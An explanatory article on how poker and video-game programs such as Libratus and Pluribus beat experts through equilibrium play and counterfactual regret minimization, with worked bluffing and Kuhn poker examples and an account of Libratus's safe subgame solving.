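# How poker, StarCraft and Dota 2 programs beat experts without modelling their minds

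## Hidden information, equilibrium play and what modelling an opponent means

Between 2017 and 2019, four computer programs beat leading human players at games in which no player can see everything that matters. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built the two that played poker. Libratus played one opponent at a time, and Pluribus played at a table of six. DeepMind built AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, a video game in which each side builds a base and an army in real time. OpenAI built OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. Their results differ in strength. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top StarCraft II league, but nobody has shown that it surpassed the best human players.

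Hidden information means facts about the state of a game that at least one player cannot see, such as an opponent's cards or army. Chess has none. People who are good at games that have it seem to rely on reading each other. A poker player who bets heavily on a worthless hand is bluffing, and the bluff works only if the opponent gives up a better hand. A StarCraft player sends a unit to scout the enemy base and guesses the enemy's plans from a few buildings. Fortune (2019), reporting on Pluribus, gave the usual view that deception and psychology can matter as much as intellect in poker. The view dates back at least to 1950, when Kuhn argued in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* against the belief that bluffing puts the game beyond the reach of mathematics.

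Yet nobody designed any of the four programs to reason about what an opponent thinks or wants. Carnegie Mellon University published a clip of Pluribus making "a massive bluff against pro players" and winning the hand. According to Brown and Sandholm (2019), Pluribus plays a fixed strategy that does not adapt to its opponents' tendencies. It would have made the same bluff, with the same probability, against anybody. The explanation starts with a theorem from 1928, and a game small enough to solve on paper shows how it works.

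### The rules of Texas hold'em

Both poker programs played no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer later turns five shared cards face up, first three together, then one, then one more. Players bet in four rounds, one after the private cards are dealt and one after each turn of shared cards. Two players must put in money before seeing any cards, the small blind and the larger big blind, so there is always a pot to win.

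A player facing a bet may fold (give up the hand and any claim to the pot), call (match the bet) or raise it. With no bet to match, a player may check (pass without betting) or bet. "No-limit" means a player can bet as much as everything they have in front of them. If all players but one fold, the remaining player takes the pot without showing any cards. Otherwise, the remaining players show their cards after the final betting round. Each player makes the best five-card hand they can from their own two cards and the five shared cards, and the best hand wins. Researchers usually report skill in mbb/game, thousandths of a big blind won per hand.

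Bluffing is possible because a player can win the pot with the worst hand at the table if the others all fold.

### Why a good player mixes

Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. A strategy is a complete plan for what to do in every situation that could come up. A pure strategy gives one action for each situation, while a mixed strategy gives each possible action a probability, and the player chooses at random using those probabilities.

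Poker players, unlike chess players, need to randomize their actions because those actions reveal information about their hidden cards. Suppose a player bets only when holding the best possible hand. Opponents who work this out will fold to every bet, and the best hand will earn almost nothing. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, their paper on Libratus, that the value of an action depends on how likely the player is to take it, so a player has to bluff sometimes but not all the time.

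Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. A predictable player can be beaten, but no opponent can win on average against someone who picks each option at random a third of the time. When both players do this, they are at a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. This is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Each strategy in the set is called an equilibrium strategy. Rock-paper-scissors is a limited example because the equilibrium player never wins on average either, and the game has nothing that resembles a bluff.

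### A bluffing game worked in full

Two poker players, A and B, have put money into a pot that now holds 1 unit. A has either the best possible hand or the worst, with equal probability, and knows which. B has a middling hand that beats the worst and loses to the best. A can check, and then the player with the better hand wins the pot, or A can bet 1. If A bets, B can fold, which gives A the pot, or call by adding 1, and then the player with the better hand wins all 3 units. Gains and losses are counted from this point on, so the money already in the pot belongs to neither player.

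A should bet with the best hand, because betting wins 1 if B folds and 2 if B calls, while checking wins only 1.

With the worst hand, A earns 0 by checking. A bluff earns 1 if B folds and loses 1 if B calls, so if B calls with probability c, the bluff is worth (1 − c) − c, or 1 − 2c. A should therefore always bluff if B calls less than half the time, and never bluff if B calls more than half the time. Neither situation can last, because B does better to call every bet if A always bluffs, and to fold to every bet if A never does. Only at c = 1/2 does A have no reason to prefer bluffing or checking, since both are worth 0.

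The same reasoning gives A's bluffing rate. Suppose A bluffs with a fraction q of the worst hands. Best and worst hands come equally often, so A makes q bluffs for every bet with a best hand, and the chance that a given bet is a bluff is q/(1 + q). If B calls, B wins 2 against a bluff (the pot plus A's bet) and loses 1 against a best hand, for an average of (2q − 1)/(1 + q). Folding earns 0, so calling and folding earn the same when q = 1/2.

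So A bets every best hand and half of the worst ones, which makes one bet in three a bluff, and B calls half the time. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, call this way of solving a game the indifference principle. Each player plays so that the opponent does equally well with any of the actions they are mixing.

A earns 0.75 on average whether B always folds, always calls or mixes the two. If B always folds, A wins 1 with the best hand and 1 with the half of the worst hands that A bluffs, which averages 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.75. If B always calls, A wins 2 with the best hand and loses 1 on each bluff, which averages 1/2 × 2 − 1/4 × 1 = 0.75.

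| A's strategy with the worst hand | B always folds | B always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Bluff half the time | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always bluff | 1.00 | 0.50 |

This derivation does not depend on what B believes about A or how easily B scares. A could announce the strategy beforehand, including the exact fractions, and B still could not hold A below 0.75, as long as A kept each individual hand secret. People seem to find this the hardest part of bluffing to accept. The bluffs pay even when B knows exactly how often A bluffs, because B cannot tell which bets are bluffs.

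Real poker contains positions close to this one. Ferguson and Ferguson give an example from five-card stud, a form of poker in which most cards lie face up. Player A shows 5, 6, 7, 8 and player B shows a pair of kings. Both players know that A wins if A's hidden card is a 4 or a 9 and loses otherwise. The chance of a good hidden card is well below one half, but the general solution covers this case. With a bet equal to the pot, A should still make one bluff for every two honest bets, and B should still call half the time. Smaller bets support fewer bluffs, so if A could bet only half the pot in the game above, A should bluff with a third of the worst hands instead of half.

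In Kuhn's own, slightly richer game, each of two players antes 1 and draws one card from a pack of three, numbered 1 to 3, and either player may bet 1. The second player has a single best strategy, which includes betting a third of the time with the 1 after the first player passes. The first player has many best strategies, and nearly all of them involve both bluffing with the 1 and sometimes passing with the unbeatable 3, which poker players call slow-playing. The best strategies depend on the size of the bet. Kuhn found that the first player should never bluff when the bet is larger than the ante but less than twice as large.

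John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, had reached a similar result with a continuous range of hands. Norman's *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* describes their solution, in which the first player bets with high and low hands and checks with the ones in between. Norman also shows that this equilibrium, in which the player always bluffs with low hands, no longer holds once the first player can choose among many bet sizes, though a modified solution in which the player bluffs with low hands only some of the time still works.

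### The minimax theorem and exploitability

The theorem of 1928 is von Neumann's minimax theorem. Write u(x, y) for what A earns on average when A plays the mixed strategy x and B plays y. For any zero-sum game with two players and finitely many pure strategies,

max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)).

On the left, A chooses first and B responds knowing A's strategy. On the right, B chooses first. By the theorem, both orders give the same number, called the value of the game. A can guarantee at least that much whatever B does, and B can prevent A from getting more whatever A does.

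The table above shows why this is surprising. Without the middle row, A must either always bluff or never bluff. If B knows which A has chosen, A can count on only 0.50. If B must instead commit to always calling or always folding, and A knows which, A earns 1.00. The gap between these payoffs is the value of knowing the other player's plan in this game. When mixed strategies are allowed, A earns 0.75 whichever player commits first, so a player who could read the opponent's whole strategy would gain nothing by it.

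A guaranteed value can still favour one player. If each player put in half of the pot, A gains an average of 0.25 per hand and B loses the same amount, because A has the better seat. This advantage cancels out if the players alternate seats. Brown and Sandholm include this condition when they state that an equilibrium player in a two-player zero-sum game does not lose on average, no matter what the opponent does.

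Exploitability is how much more a strategy loses to its worst-case opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. In the bluffing game, always bluffing has an exploitability of 0.25, since a B who always calls brings A down from 0.75 to 0.50. Never bluffing is equally exploitable, by a B who always folds. Full no-limit hold'em is far too large for anyone to compute an exact equilibrium, so the poker programs approximate one, and exploitability is the natural measure of the error.

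### What an opponent model gains and what it risks

Suppose A has never seen B call. The balanced strategy earns A 0.75 a hand against B, the same as against anyone else, so B loses nothing by never calling. Betting every hand would earn A 1.00, a gain of 0.25. But if B then switches to calling every bet, A earns 0.50, which is 0.25 less than the balanced strategy earns.

A only has to predict whether B will call more or less than half the time. If B calls with probability c, always betting earns 1 − c/2, which is better than 0.75 whenever c is below one half. The difficult part is continuing to be right, because B may notice what A is doing, or may have folded on purpose to invite it.

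Brown and Sandholm mostly left exploitation out of Libratus because a program that tries to exploit its opponent can itself be exploited. They make an exception for methods that exploit only within safe limits. Their Pluribus paper adds that existing techniques for exploiting opponents need to observe too many hands to compete with humans outside small games. Human players face a similar problem. A lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare poker course describes a tight style, with big bets on good hands and few bluffs, that wins among friends who overvalue their cards. He says a player who takes this style to a Las Vegas casino starts "getting eaten alive".

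An equilibrium player profits from only some of its opponent's mistakes. Against a B who calls half the time, for instance, an A who checks the best hand earns 1 with it, when a bet would have earned 1.5. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, note that researchers on chess-like games saw early on that real opponents have biases and limited powers of calculation, and that a program that takes these into account can beat the minimax result. Hold'em offers many more chances than the toy game for mistakes that an equilibrium player does profit from, so a program that never looks for weaknesses can still win by a wide margin. It will probably win less from weak players than a skilled exploiter would.

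### Policies, value functions and self-play

Hold'em and StarCraft II are too large to write out as a table and solve by hand, so a program stores its mixed strategy as a policy, a rule the computer can run to turn what it has observed into probabilities over actions. The rule is usually a neural network.

Many programs also use a value function, which estimates how well a player will do on average from a given situation onward. This works well in chess, because a position has a definite value under best play. When information is hidden, a situation's value depends on the players' strategies. If A has bet with the worst hand, for example, the situation is worth 1 to A if B folds and −1 if B calls.

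The programs found their strategies largely through self-play, in which a program improves by playing against current or past copies of itself. Pluribus used no human games and began with random play. Self-play alone can fail to reach an equilibrium, as the bluffing game shows. If A starts by always bluffing and each side in turn learns the best reply to the other's latest strategy, B learns to call every bet. A then stops bluffing, B responds by folding to every bet, and A goes back to bluffing every time. The loop never ends, and at every point in it the latest copy of A is exploitable by 0.25. Averaged over the loop, though, A bluffs half the time and B calls half the time, which is the equilibrium. Counterfactual regret minimization, the family of algorithms behind both poker programs, uses this kind of averaging and has been proven to converge in two-player zero-sum games.

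No such proof exists for the methods behind AlphaStar and OpenAI Five. Brown and Sandholm suggest this may be why people learned to beat AIs in StarCraft II and Dota 2 after gaining experience against them.

### Three meanings of "modelling the opponent"

The phrase covers at least three different things, and arguments about whether these programs "understand" their opponents often slide from one to another.

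One is a probability over what the game hides, meaning the cards in an opponent's hand or the units in an unseen part of the map. Poker players call the probabilities for an opponent's possible hands a range. Before A acts in the bluffing game, B gives A's worst hand a probability of 1/2. If A bets, ordinary conditional probability lowers this to 1/3, because A bets every best hand and only half of the worst ones. The calculation uses the deal, the betting and an assumed strategy for A, but nothing about A as an individual. Pluribus also tracks how likely it would have been to reach the current situation with each hand it might hold itself, so that its bets do not give away its real hand.

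An opponent model is a prediction of how a particular opponent plays, based on that opponent's behaviour. "B has folded to forty bets in a row and will fold to the next" is an opponent model. Albrecht and Stone define the term more broadly, as any function from the observed history to a prediction about another agent, such as its next action, type or goals. An early example is fictitious play, from 1951, in which each player assumes that the other will keep choosing each action as often as in the past. Such a model can be just a count of actions, without assuming that the opponent thinks.

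A model of a mind represents what another player believes, wants or intends in order to predict what they will do. Albrecht and Stone's survey describes methods that do this explicitly. To choose a move, player A simulates player B's decision, which depends on what B expects A to do, which in turn depends on what B thinks A believes about B, and so on until the program stops at a fixed depth. One line of this work distinguishes "intentional" models, which attribute beliefs to the other agent, from "sub-intentional" models, which only map observations to actions. People seem to use few levels of this reasoning. A study cited in the survey fitted a recursive model to a large body of human play and found an average of about 1.5 levels.

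The minimax argument shows that the guarantee requires neither an opponent model nor a model of a mind. A poker player who thinks "he expects a bluff, so he will call, so I should bet only good hands, but he knows that too" is repeating the cycle of the naive self-play above. The balanced strategy is safe however far this reasoning goes, because it earns 0.75 whatever B concludes. Finding that strategy still requires probabilities over hidden cards. Calculating how often A should bluff meant calculating how likely a bet was to be a bluff, and a program that recomputes its strategy during play has to do similar calculations.

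The minimax calculation does contain a small theory of the opponent's mind. Albrecht and Stone report that minimax search is a special case of recursive modelling in which the opponent is assumed to want exactly the opposite of what the player wants. But the guarantee holds even if that assumption is false. If B is drunk, or wants A to win, B still cannot push the balanced A below 0.75.

A program may also have an opponent model even if it doesn't need one. Albrecht and Stone distinguish explicit models from implicit ones, where other parts of the program encode facts about how opponents behave without producing a separate prediction. A network trained on millions of games might hold a good deal of this information, and the minimax theorem has no bearing on whether it does. The theorem also doesn't cover information that escapes other than through the betting. Ferguson and Ferguson mention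 "tells", the mannerisms and hesitations that give a hand away. Players can ignore other people's tells and keep the guarantee, but they lose it if they have tells of their own.

All of this holds only for two-sided zero-sum games. Dota 2 has ten players but qualifies because Brown and Sandholm count a team as a single player if its members share one objective and can communicate freely. Six-player poker does not qualify, because an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player who uses it when there are more than two sides. The argument also helps little in games where players have to negotiate or cooperate and what works depends on a partner's actual habits. Albrecht and Stone call modelling other agents a key requirement for working together when the agents have no agreed way to coordinate or communicate.

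## How regret minimization computes a poker strategy

Solving the bluffing game took two equations, one for each player's mixture. Two-player hold'em has more than 10^14 decision points even when the rules fix the size of every bet, so nobody solves it that way. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) finds the mixtures through self-play. After each iteration, both simulated players shift towards the actions that would have earned them more. The running total of these missed winnings is called regret.

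### Regret matching

*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) begins with one round of rock-paper-scissors for a dollar. The player chooses rock, the opponent chooses paper, and the player loses $1. Paper would have drawn, and scissors would have won $1. The regret for an action is what it would have earned against the same opponent's choice, minus what the player earned. The regrets are therefore 0 − (−1) = 1 for paper, 1 − (−1) = 2 for scissors and 0 for rock. Regret matching then gives each action a probability in proportion to its positive regret, so in the next round the player chooses paper with probability 1/3, scissors with probability 2/3 and rock with probability 0.

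Suppose the player draws scissors next and the opponent plays rock. This round adds regrets of 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. The totals are now 1, 3 and 2, so the player next chooses rock with probability 1/6, paper with 1/2 and scissors with 1/3.

Neller and Lanctot warn that an opponent who kept the same totals could predict each bias and exploit it. But the damage is limited. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) restates David Blackwell's 1956 result that, whatever the opponent does, the total regret after T rounds is at most L√(|A|T), where |A| is the number of actions and L is the largest possible gap between what two actions earn in one round. In rock-paper-scissors L is $2, so after 10,000 rounds the average regret is at most about 3.5 cents a round.

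### Why the average strategy approaches equilibrium

If players A and B both use regret matching until each has an average regret of at most ε, their average strategies, each taken over all the strategies that player has used, form an approximate equilibrium. Let w be A's average winnings. Because A's regret is small, no strategy could have earned A more than w + ε on average against B's average strategy. Because B's regret is small too, no strategy of B's could have held A's average winnings below w − ε against A's average strategy. So when both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching.

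The argument works only for zero-sum games because it uses the same w as both A's winnings and B's losses. Neller and Lanctot note that in other games, regret matching leads only to a correlated equilibrium, a looser condition in which the players' choices may depend on a shared signal.

The argument does not apply to the latest strategy, which can keep swinging, as naive self-play does when it cycles between always and never bluffing. Neller and Lanctot call this the most commonly misunderstood point about CFR.

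### From one decision to a whole game

A poker player makes several decisions without seeing the opponent's hand. An information set is a group of game states that the player to act cannot tell apart. In Kuhn's three-card game, a player who holds the 2 and faces a bet may be up against the 1 or the 3. Those two states form one information set, so the player has to use the same mixture in both. The game has 12 information sets.

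Poker has far too many complete strategies for regret matching to treat each one as a single action in practice. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, give the example of Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and 288 information sets, which has over 10^86 pure strategies. In 2007 Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, instead kept a separate regret total for each action at each information set. They proved that a player's overall regret is never more than the sum of the positive local regrets, so driving each local regret towards zero also drives overall regret towards zero.

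For that to work, the local regrets need the right weights. The counterfactual value of action a at information set I, for player i, is

v(I, a) = sum over the states h in I of π₋ᵢ(h) × u(h, a).

Here u(h, a) is what player i earns on average by taking a in state h if everyone follows the current strategies from then on. The weight π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to h. It is "counterfactual" because it leaves out player i's own choices, as if player i had been trying to reach h. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this keeps the updates from vanishing at information sets that play rarely reaches. For example, a player who currently never checks a certain hand still needs to learn what checking it would lead to.

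With σₜ(I, a) for the probability of action a in iteration t, the counterfactual regret is the action's value minus the value of the current mixture:

rₜ(I, a) = vₜ(I, a) − sum over actions b of σₜ(I, b) × vₜ(I, b).

Write R(I, a) for the total of these regrets so far. The strategy for the next iteration is regret matching again:

σₜ₊₁(I, a) = max(R(I, a), 0) / sum over actions b of max(R(I, b), 0),

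or equal probabilities if no total is positive. The output at the end is the average strategy, in which each iteration counts in proportion to how likely the player's own choices were to reach I.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that after T iterations the average overall regret of player i is at most

Δ × |Iᵢ| × √|Aᵢ| / √T,

where Δ is the difference between the player's best and worst payoffs, |Iᵢ| is the number of the player's information sets and |Aᵢ| is the largest number of actions at any of them. For Kuhn's game this is 4 × 6 × √2 / √T, so a guarantee of 0.01 chips a hand takes about 11.5 million iterations. The bound is pessimistic. It implies that the iterations needed grow with the square of the number of information sets, but in their poker experiments Zinkevich and colleagues measured growth that was only linear.

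### Four iterations of Kuhn poker

Kuhn's game has three cards and bets of 1, which makes it small enough to work through by hand. If player 1 passes and player 2 bets, player 1 can call or give up. Giving up loses the ante of 1, and after a call the player with the higher card wins 2. The figures below come from applying the formula to all six deals and updating both players at the same time.

In the first iteration, each player passes or bets with probability 1/2. Suppose player 2 holds the 1, the worst card, and player 1 has passed. Passing loses 1 for certain. Betting wins 1 if player 1 gives up and loses 2 if player 1 calls, which averages −0.5 because player 1 is still choosing at random. Bluffing loses less on average, so betting gets a positive regret.

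Player 1 is in a similar position when first to act with the 1. Betting averages −0.5 and passing −1.25, because after passing, player 1 will sometimes call a bet with the worst card. The current mixture averages −0.875, so the regrets are +0.375 for betting and −0.375 for passing. (Strictly, each regret should be multiplied by 1/3, the chance of getting that card, but this factor is constant at the first decision and cancels out.) Betting also comes out ahead with the 2 and the 3, so player 1 bets with every card in the second iteration.

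The bluff now fails because player 2 has switched to folding the 1 and calling with the 2 and the 3. Betting the 1 loses 2 every time, while passing loses 1. This adds 1 to the regret for passing, which brings the totals to 0.375 for betting and 0.625 for passing, so player 1 bluffs with probability 3/8 in the third iteration. With the 3, betting earns 1.5 on average, but passing earns 2, because player 2 now bets every card after a pass and player 1 can call. The regret totals become 0.375 for betting and 0.125 for passing, so player 1 starts to slow-play, passing the unbeatable card a quarter of the time.

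| Probability that | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 | Known solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| player 1 bets the 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.375 | 0 | p, anywhere from 0 to 1/3 |
| player 1 bets the 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 3p |
| player 2 bets the 1 after a pass | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1/3 |
| player 2 calls a bet with the 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1/3 |

The third row stays at 1.00 for an extra iteration because of the weights. Player 1 never passes in the second iteration, so the weight π₋ᵢ is zero for everything player 2 might do after a pass, and those totals do not change. Player 1's own decisions after a pass keep updating.

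Four iterations are far too few, and the strategies are still changing sharply. But player 2 has only one equilibrium strategy in this game, so player 2's averages must approach the two thirds in the last column. Player 1's averages approach the family of solutions described by p. The last column is easy to check. If player 1 bets the 3 three times as often as the 1, then player 2, holding the 2, faces three bets with the 3 for every bluff. Calling then averages −1, the same as folding.

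The program bluffs with the 1 because betting that card sometimes loses less than passing it. Nobody told the program to bluff, and the formula has no term for deception.

### What goes into the calculation about opponents

The inputs are the rules of the game, the payoffs and the program's own simulated play. Computing π₋ᵢ requires the opponent's exact strategy. The program wouldn't have this against a person, but in training it controls both sides and can look up the other player's strategy table.

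The weights amount to a range. In the third iteration, player 1 passes with the 1 with probability 5/8 and with the 3 with probability 1/4. When player 2 holds the 2 and player 1 passes, the weights on those two cards are in the ratio 5 to 2, so the hidden card is the 1 with probability 5/7. This inference is correct for the simulated player 1 but may not be for anyone else. After training, plain CFR looks up its probabilities in a table, and a real opponent's play doesn't change them.

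Brown and Sandholm likewise report that the techniques in Libratus use no human games and no expert knowledge of poker.

### Sampling

A full iteration visits every state of the game, which is impractical for big games. In 2007, Zinkevich and colleagues worked on a simplified version of limit hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes, and grouped similar cards to reduce it to 1.65 trillion states. In each iteration they sampled one deal and updated only the 18,496 states that could follow from it. One processor core ran about 750 iterations a second. After 200 million iterations, the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, yet a worst-case opponent could win less than 13 thousandths of a bet per hand from it. After 2 billion iterations, such an opponent could win 2.2 thousandths of a bet per hand.

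Those figures hold only inside the simplified game, and the difference from the real game is large. Bowling and colleagues list the University of Alberta's 2007 competition program, built with a variant of CFR, at 298 mbb/game in the real game, where a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/game.

Marc Lanctot and colleagues generalized the shortcut in 2009 as Monte Carlo CFR. In the version that Brown and Sandholm describe, one player tries every action at each decision while the opponent draws a single action from the current strategy. At the end of the hand, the program works back up the tree, using the results to update the first player's regrets, and then the players swap roles. According to *Monopoly Deal* (2025), which applies the method to the card game of that name, the sampled updates equal the full ones on average, so the method is still guaranteed to converge. Sampling makes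 each update noisier, however, so more iterations are needed to average out the noise.

### CFR+ and the solution of limit hold'em

Oskari Tammelin's CFR+ goes the other way and sweeps the whole game every time. It also lets the players take turns updating, so that the second responds to the first one's newest strategy, and it gives later iterations more weight in the average. The most important change is to reset any negative regret total to zero:

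Q(I, a) ← max(Q(I, a) + r(I, a), 0).

The hand calculation shows why this helps. After four iterations, player 1's total for betting the 1 is −1.25. If player 2 then began folding often enough that a bluff beat a pass by 0.25 per iteration, ordinary regret matching would need six more iterations to bring the total above zero and start bluffing, but with the reset it would need only one.

Tammelin and colleagues proved only the same kind of convergence bound for CFR+ as for CFR, but CFR+ was much faster in practice. On matrix games with a thousand strategies per player, CFR+ reduced exploitability to 0.0001 in 331 iterations, while CFR had not reached that level after 10,000.

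In 2015, Bowling, Tammelin and two colleagues announced that they had used CFR+ to solve two-player limit hold'em. The game has 3.19 × 10^14 information sets, or 1.38 × 10^13 after merging those that differ only by swapping suits. Storing the regrets and the strategy would have taken 262 terabytes, but compression cut this to about 11. The computation ran for 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores, about 900 core-years, and finished 1,579 iterations.

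The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/game. Bowling and colleagues call a game "essentially solved" if a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish the strategy from a perfect one. They imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years, and always makes the best possible reply. Against a strategy exploitable by about 1 mbb/game, this person would still have a 1 in 20 chance of finishing behind because of luck in the cards. Cepheus meets this statistical standard, though it is still very slightly beatable in principle.

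Cepheus plays the last strategy from its training run, although the theory covers only the average strategy. Bowling and colleagues also computed the average, found it more exploitable, and discarded it. This was safe because they could calculate the exploitability of either strategy exactly.

The same calculation showed that a program can lose only narrowly to a near-perfect equilibrium player and still be highly exploitable. Alberta's 2009 competition entry lost only 18.9 mbb/game to Cepheus, but its exploitability was 440.8 mbb/game, more than twenty times as much.

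### Later variants, and a simpler rival

Most work since then has been on making CFR faster or fitting it into a neural network. Discounted versions shrink old regrets so that early, nearly random play matters less. Predictive versions add a guess at the next regret before choosing a strategy, then drop the guess.

Researchers still cannot fully explain why CFR+ is so fast. Li and Huang (2026) write in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* that taking turns often speeds it up by a factor of ten to a hundred. Their experiments count against the simplest form of the usual explanation, that seeing the other player's fresh strategy works like a perfect prediction. In a family of two-by-two games, they gave two algorithms the same fresh information. One added it permanently to its regret totals, as turn-taking does, and the other used it once as a prediction and discarded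 it. The second ended up between 5 and 154 times further from equilibrium than the first, with a median of about 29. Their theorem about why the two diverge depends on conditions that they observed numerically but have not proved.

When a game is too large to store its regrets in a table, a neural network has to estimate them. Xu, Li and colleagues built a neural version of the discounted and predictive variants in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025). They report that it converged faster than comparable neural methods on standard test games and played more strongly in a large poker game.

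Programs that use a neural network may not need any of this machinery. Policy-gradient methods, the standard tools of reinforcement learning, adjust a network so that it becomes more likely to choose the actions that earned more. Researchers had long assumed that these methods fail in games with hidden information because self-play makes their strategies cycle instead of settling. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that earlier comparisons had tuned the methods badly, in particular by rewarding randomness too little. A policy is less likely to keep cycling in response to its opponent if it is penalized for becoming too predictable and can change only a little at each step.

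Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs to compute exact exploitability in five games with millions of information states, among them liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Over 7,000 training runs, the specialized methods did not beat the generic ones. This is strong evidence about neural methods on games of this size, but only one of the four specialized methods, ESCHER, descends from CFR, and the comparison did not include Xu and colleagues' algorithm. Rudolph and colleagues themselves describe CFR as the accepted gold standard when a table fits in memory.

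## Libratus: two-player no-limit poker

Removing the limit on bets increases the number of decision points in two-player hold'em from about 10^13 to 10^161. Brown and Sandholm quote the larger figure for the version researchers use, where both players start each hand with $20,000, the big blind is $100 and a bet can be any whole number of dollars. A player can have nearly 20,000 possible actions at a single decision. No computer could visit every decision point even once, so researchers cannot run counterfactual regret minimization directly on this game.

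Before the match, Libratus solved a much smaller version of the game to get a complete but rough strategy, called the blueprint. It then worked out the later part of each hand in more detail while playing, and extended the blueprint overnight. Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus*, a short paper on the program's design, that the total computation was about 25 million core hours. More than half went on experiments and evaluation, and the blueprint took about 6 million.

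### Grouping bets and hands

The smaller game, called an abstraction, treats similar bets as the same bet and similar hands as the same hand. Most of its bet sizes are simple fractions or multiples of the pot, chosen based on what the best earlier programs tended to bet. If an opponent bets $101, the program can respond as if the bet were $100.

The program groups similar hands in the same way. A flush is five cards of one suit, and a king-high flush is only slightly better than a queen-high one, so the program can usually play them alike. In the first two betting rounds, the blueprint keeps every hand separate. In the third, it sorts 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million groups, about 22 to a group. In the fourth, it sorts 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups, about 1,900 to a group. These simplifications reduce the game to roughly 10^12 decision points.

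The drawback is that all the hands in a group share one strategy, even if they ought to be played differently. Brown and Sandholm's version of sampled regret minimization mostly skips actions with very negative regret, which made the calculation about three times faster. The skipping also reduces the drawback slightly, because situations no sensible player would reach stop influencing their group's strategy.

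Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their own program and the winner of the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The blueprint alone was no better than Baby Tartanian8, losing by 8 mbb/game with a margin of error of 15. With the calculations during play added, Libratus won by 63 mbb/game, with a margin of error of 28. So most of the improvement came from how Libratus handled the later part of a hand.

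### Why the rest of a hand cannot be solved alone

Unlike a chess program, a poker program can't just search forward from a position without considering how it arose. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show why with a game called Coin Toss. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only player A sees it. A can sell the coin, which earns 0.50 on average if it landed heads and loses 0.50 on average if it landed tails. Or A can play, in which case player B guesses how the coin landed. A loses 1 if B is right and wins 1 if B is wrong.

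Suppose B guesses heads with probability g. Playing then earns A, on average, 1 − 2g with heads and 2g − 1 with tails. To make playing no better for A than selling, B needs 1 − 2g to be at most 0.50 and 2g − 1 to be at most −0.50. Only g = 1/4 satisfies both, and A then earns 0 on average across heads and tails.

If the selling prices are swapped, so that tails is worth 0.50 and heads −0.50, B should guess heads three quarters of the time. The possible outcomes once A decides to play are the same as before, so B's best strategy depends on what A could have got by selling instead.

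In poker, a subgame is everything that could follow from the bets and shared cards so far, including every combination of private hands. Earlier programs that solved subgames during play assumed that the opponent had been following the blueprint. They worked out the opponent's range from that assumption and solved the rest of the hand as if the range were correct. Brown and Sandholm call this unsafe subgame solving.

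Coin Toss shows what can go wrong. Suppose a crude blueprint has A play three quarters of the heads coins and half of the tails coins. If A has played, the coin is heads with probability 3/5, so B's best response to the blueprint is to guess heads every time. But A need not follow the blueprint. A can sell every heads coin for 0.50 and play every tails coin for 1, an average of 0.75. B's strategy in the blueprint is to guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise give up and pay A 1. B's more careful calculation makes B easier to beat, because the blueprint strategy would have held A to an average of 0.50.

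### Safe subgame solving

The safe method starts by using the blueprint to estimate what each hand the opponent might hold is worth from this point on. This estimate is called the hand's alternative payoff. The method does not require knowing how the opponent reached this point.

The program then builds an augmented subgame, which is the rest of the hand with an extra decision at the start. It deals the simulated opponent a random hand and deals itself a hand from its own range. The opponent sees its hand and either takes the alternative payoff, which ends the game, or plays on. The subgame is much more detailed than in the blueprint and does not group hands. The program solves the augmented game for both sides and keeps only its own strategy.

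The extra decision makes the method safe. If the new strategy let the opponent earn more with some hand than its alternative payoff, the simulated opponent would play on with that hand and the program would lose money. The solution therefore tends to keep the opponent's earnings with each hand at or below the alternative payoff. When the payoffs are exact, this is always possible, because the program could go back to the blueprint and the opponent would earn exactly as much with each hand as before.

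In Coin Toss, the alternative payoffs from the crude blueprint are 0 for heads and 0.50 for tails. To keep A's payoff from the guess at or below these values, B has to guess heads between half and three quarters of the time, which rules out the disastrous answer of always guessing heads. One version of the method has B guess heads with probability g = 5/8, which puts A's payoff below the alternative by the same amount for either coin. A can then earn at most 0.375.

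That is better than the blueprint but still well short of the ideal result, which is 0, because B is guarding against A playing a heads coin when A would do better to sell it. Against the blueprint, playing a heads coin earns A 0, while selling it earns 0.50. B can therefore let A earn up to 0.50 from playing a heads coin without giving A a reason to play it. This allows B to guess heads as little as a quarter of the time, which is the best strategy.

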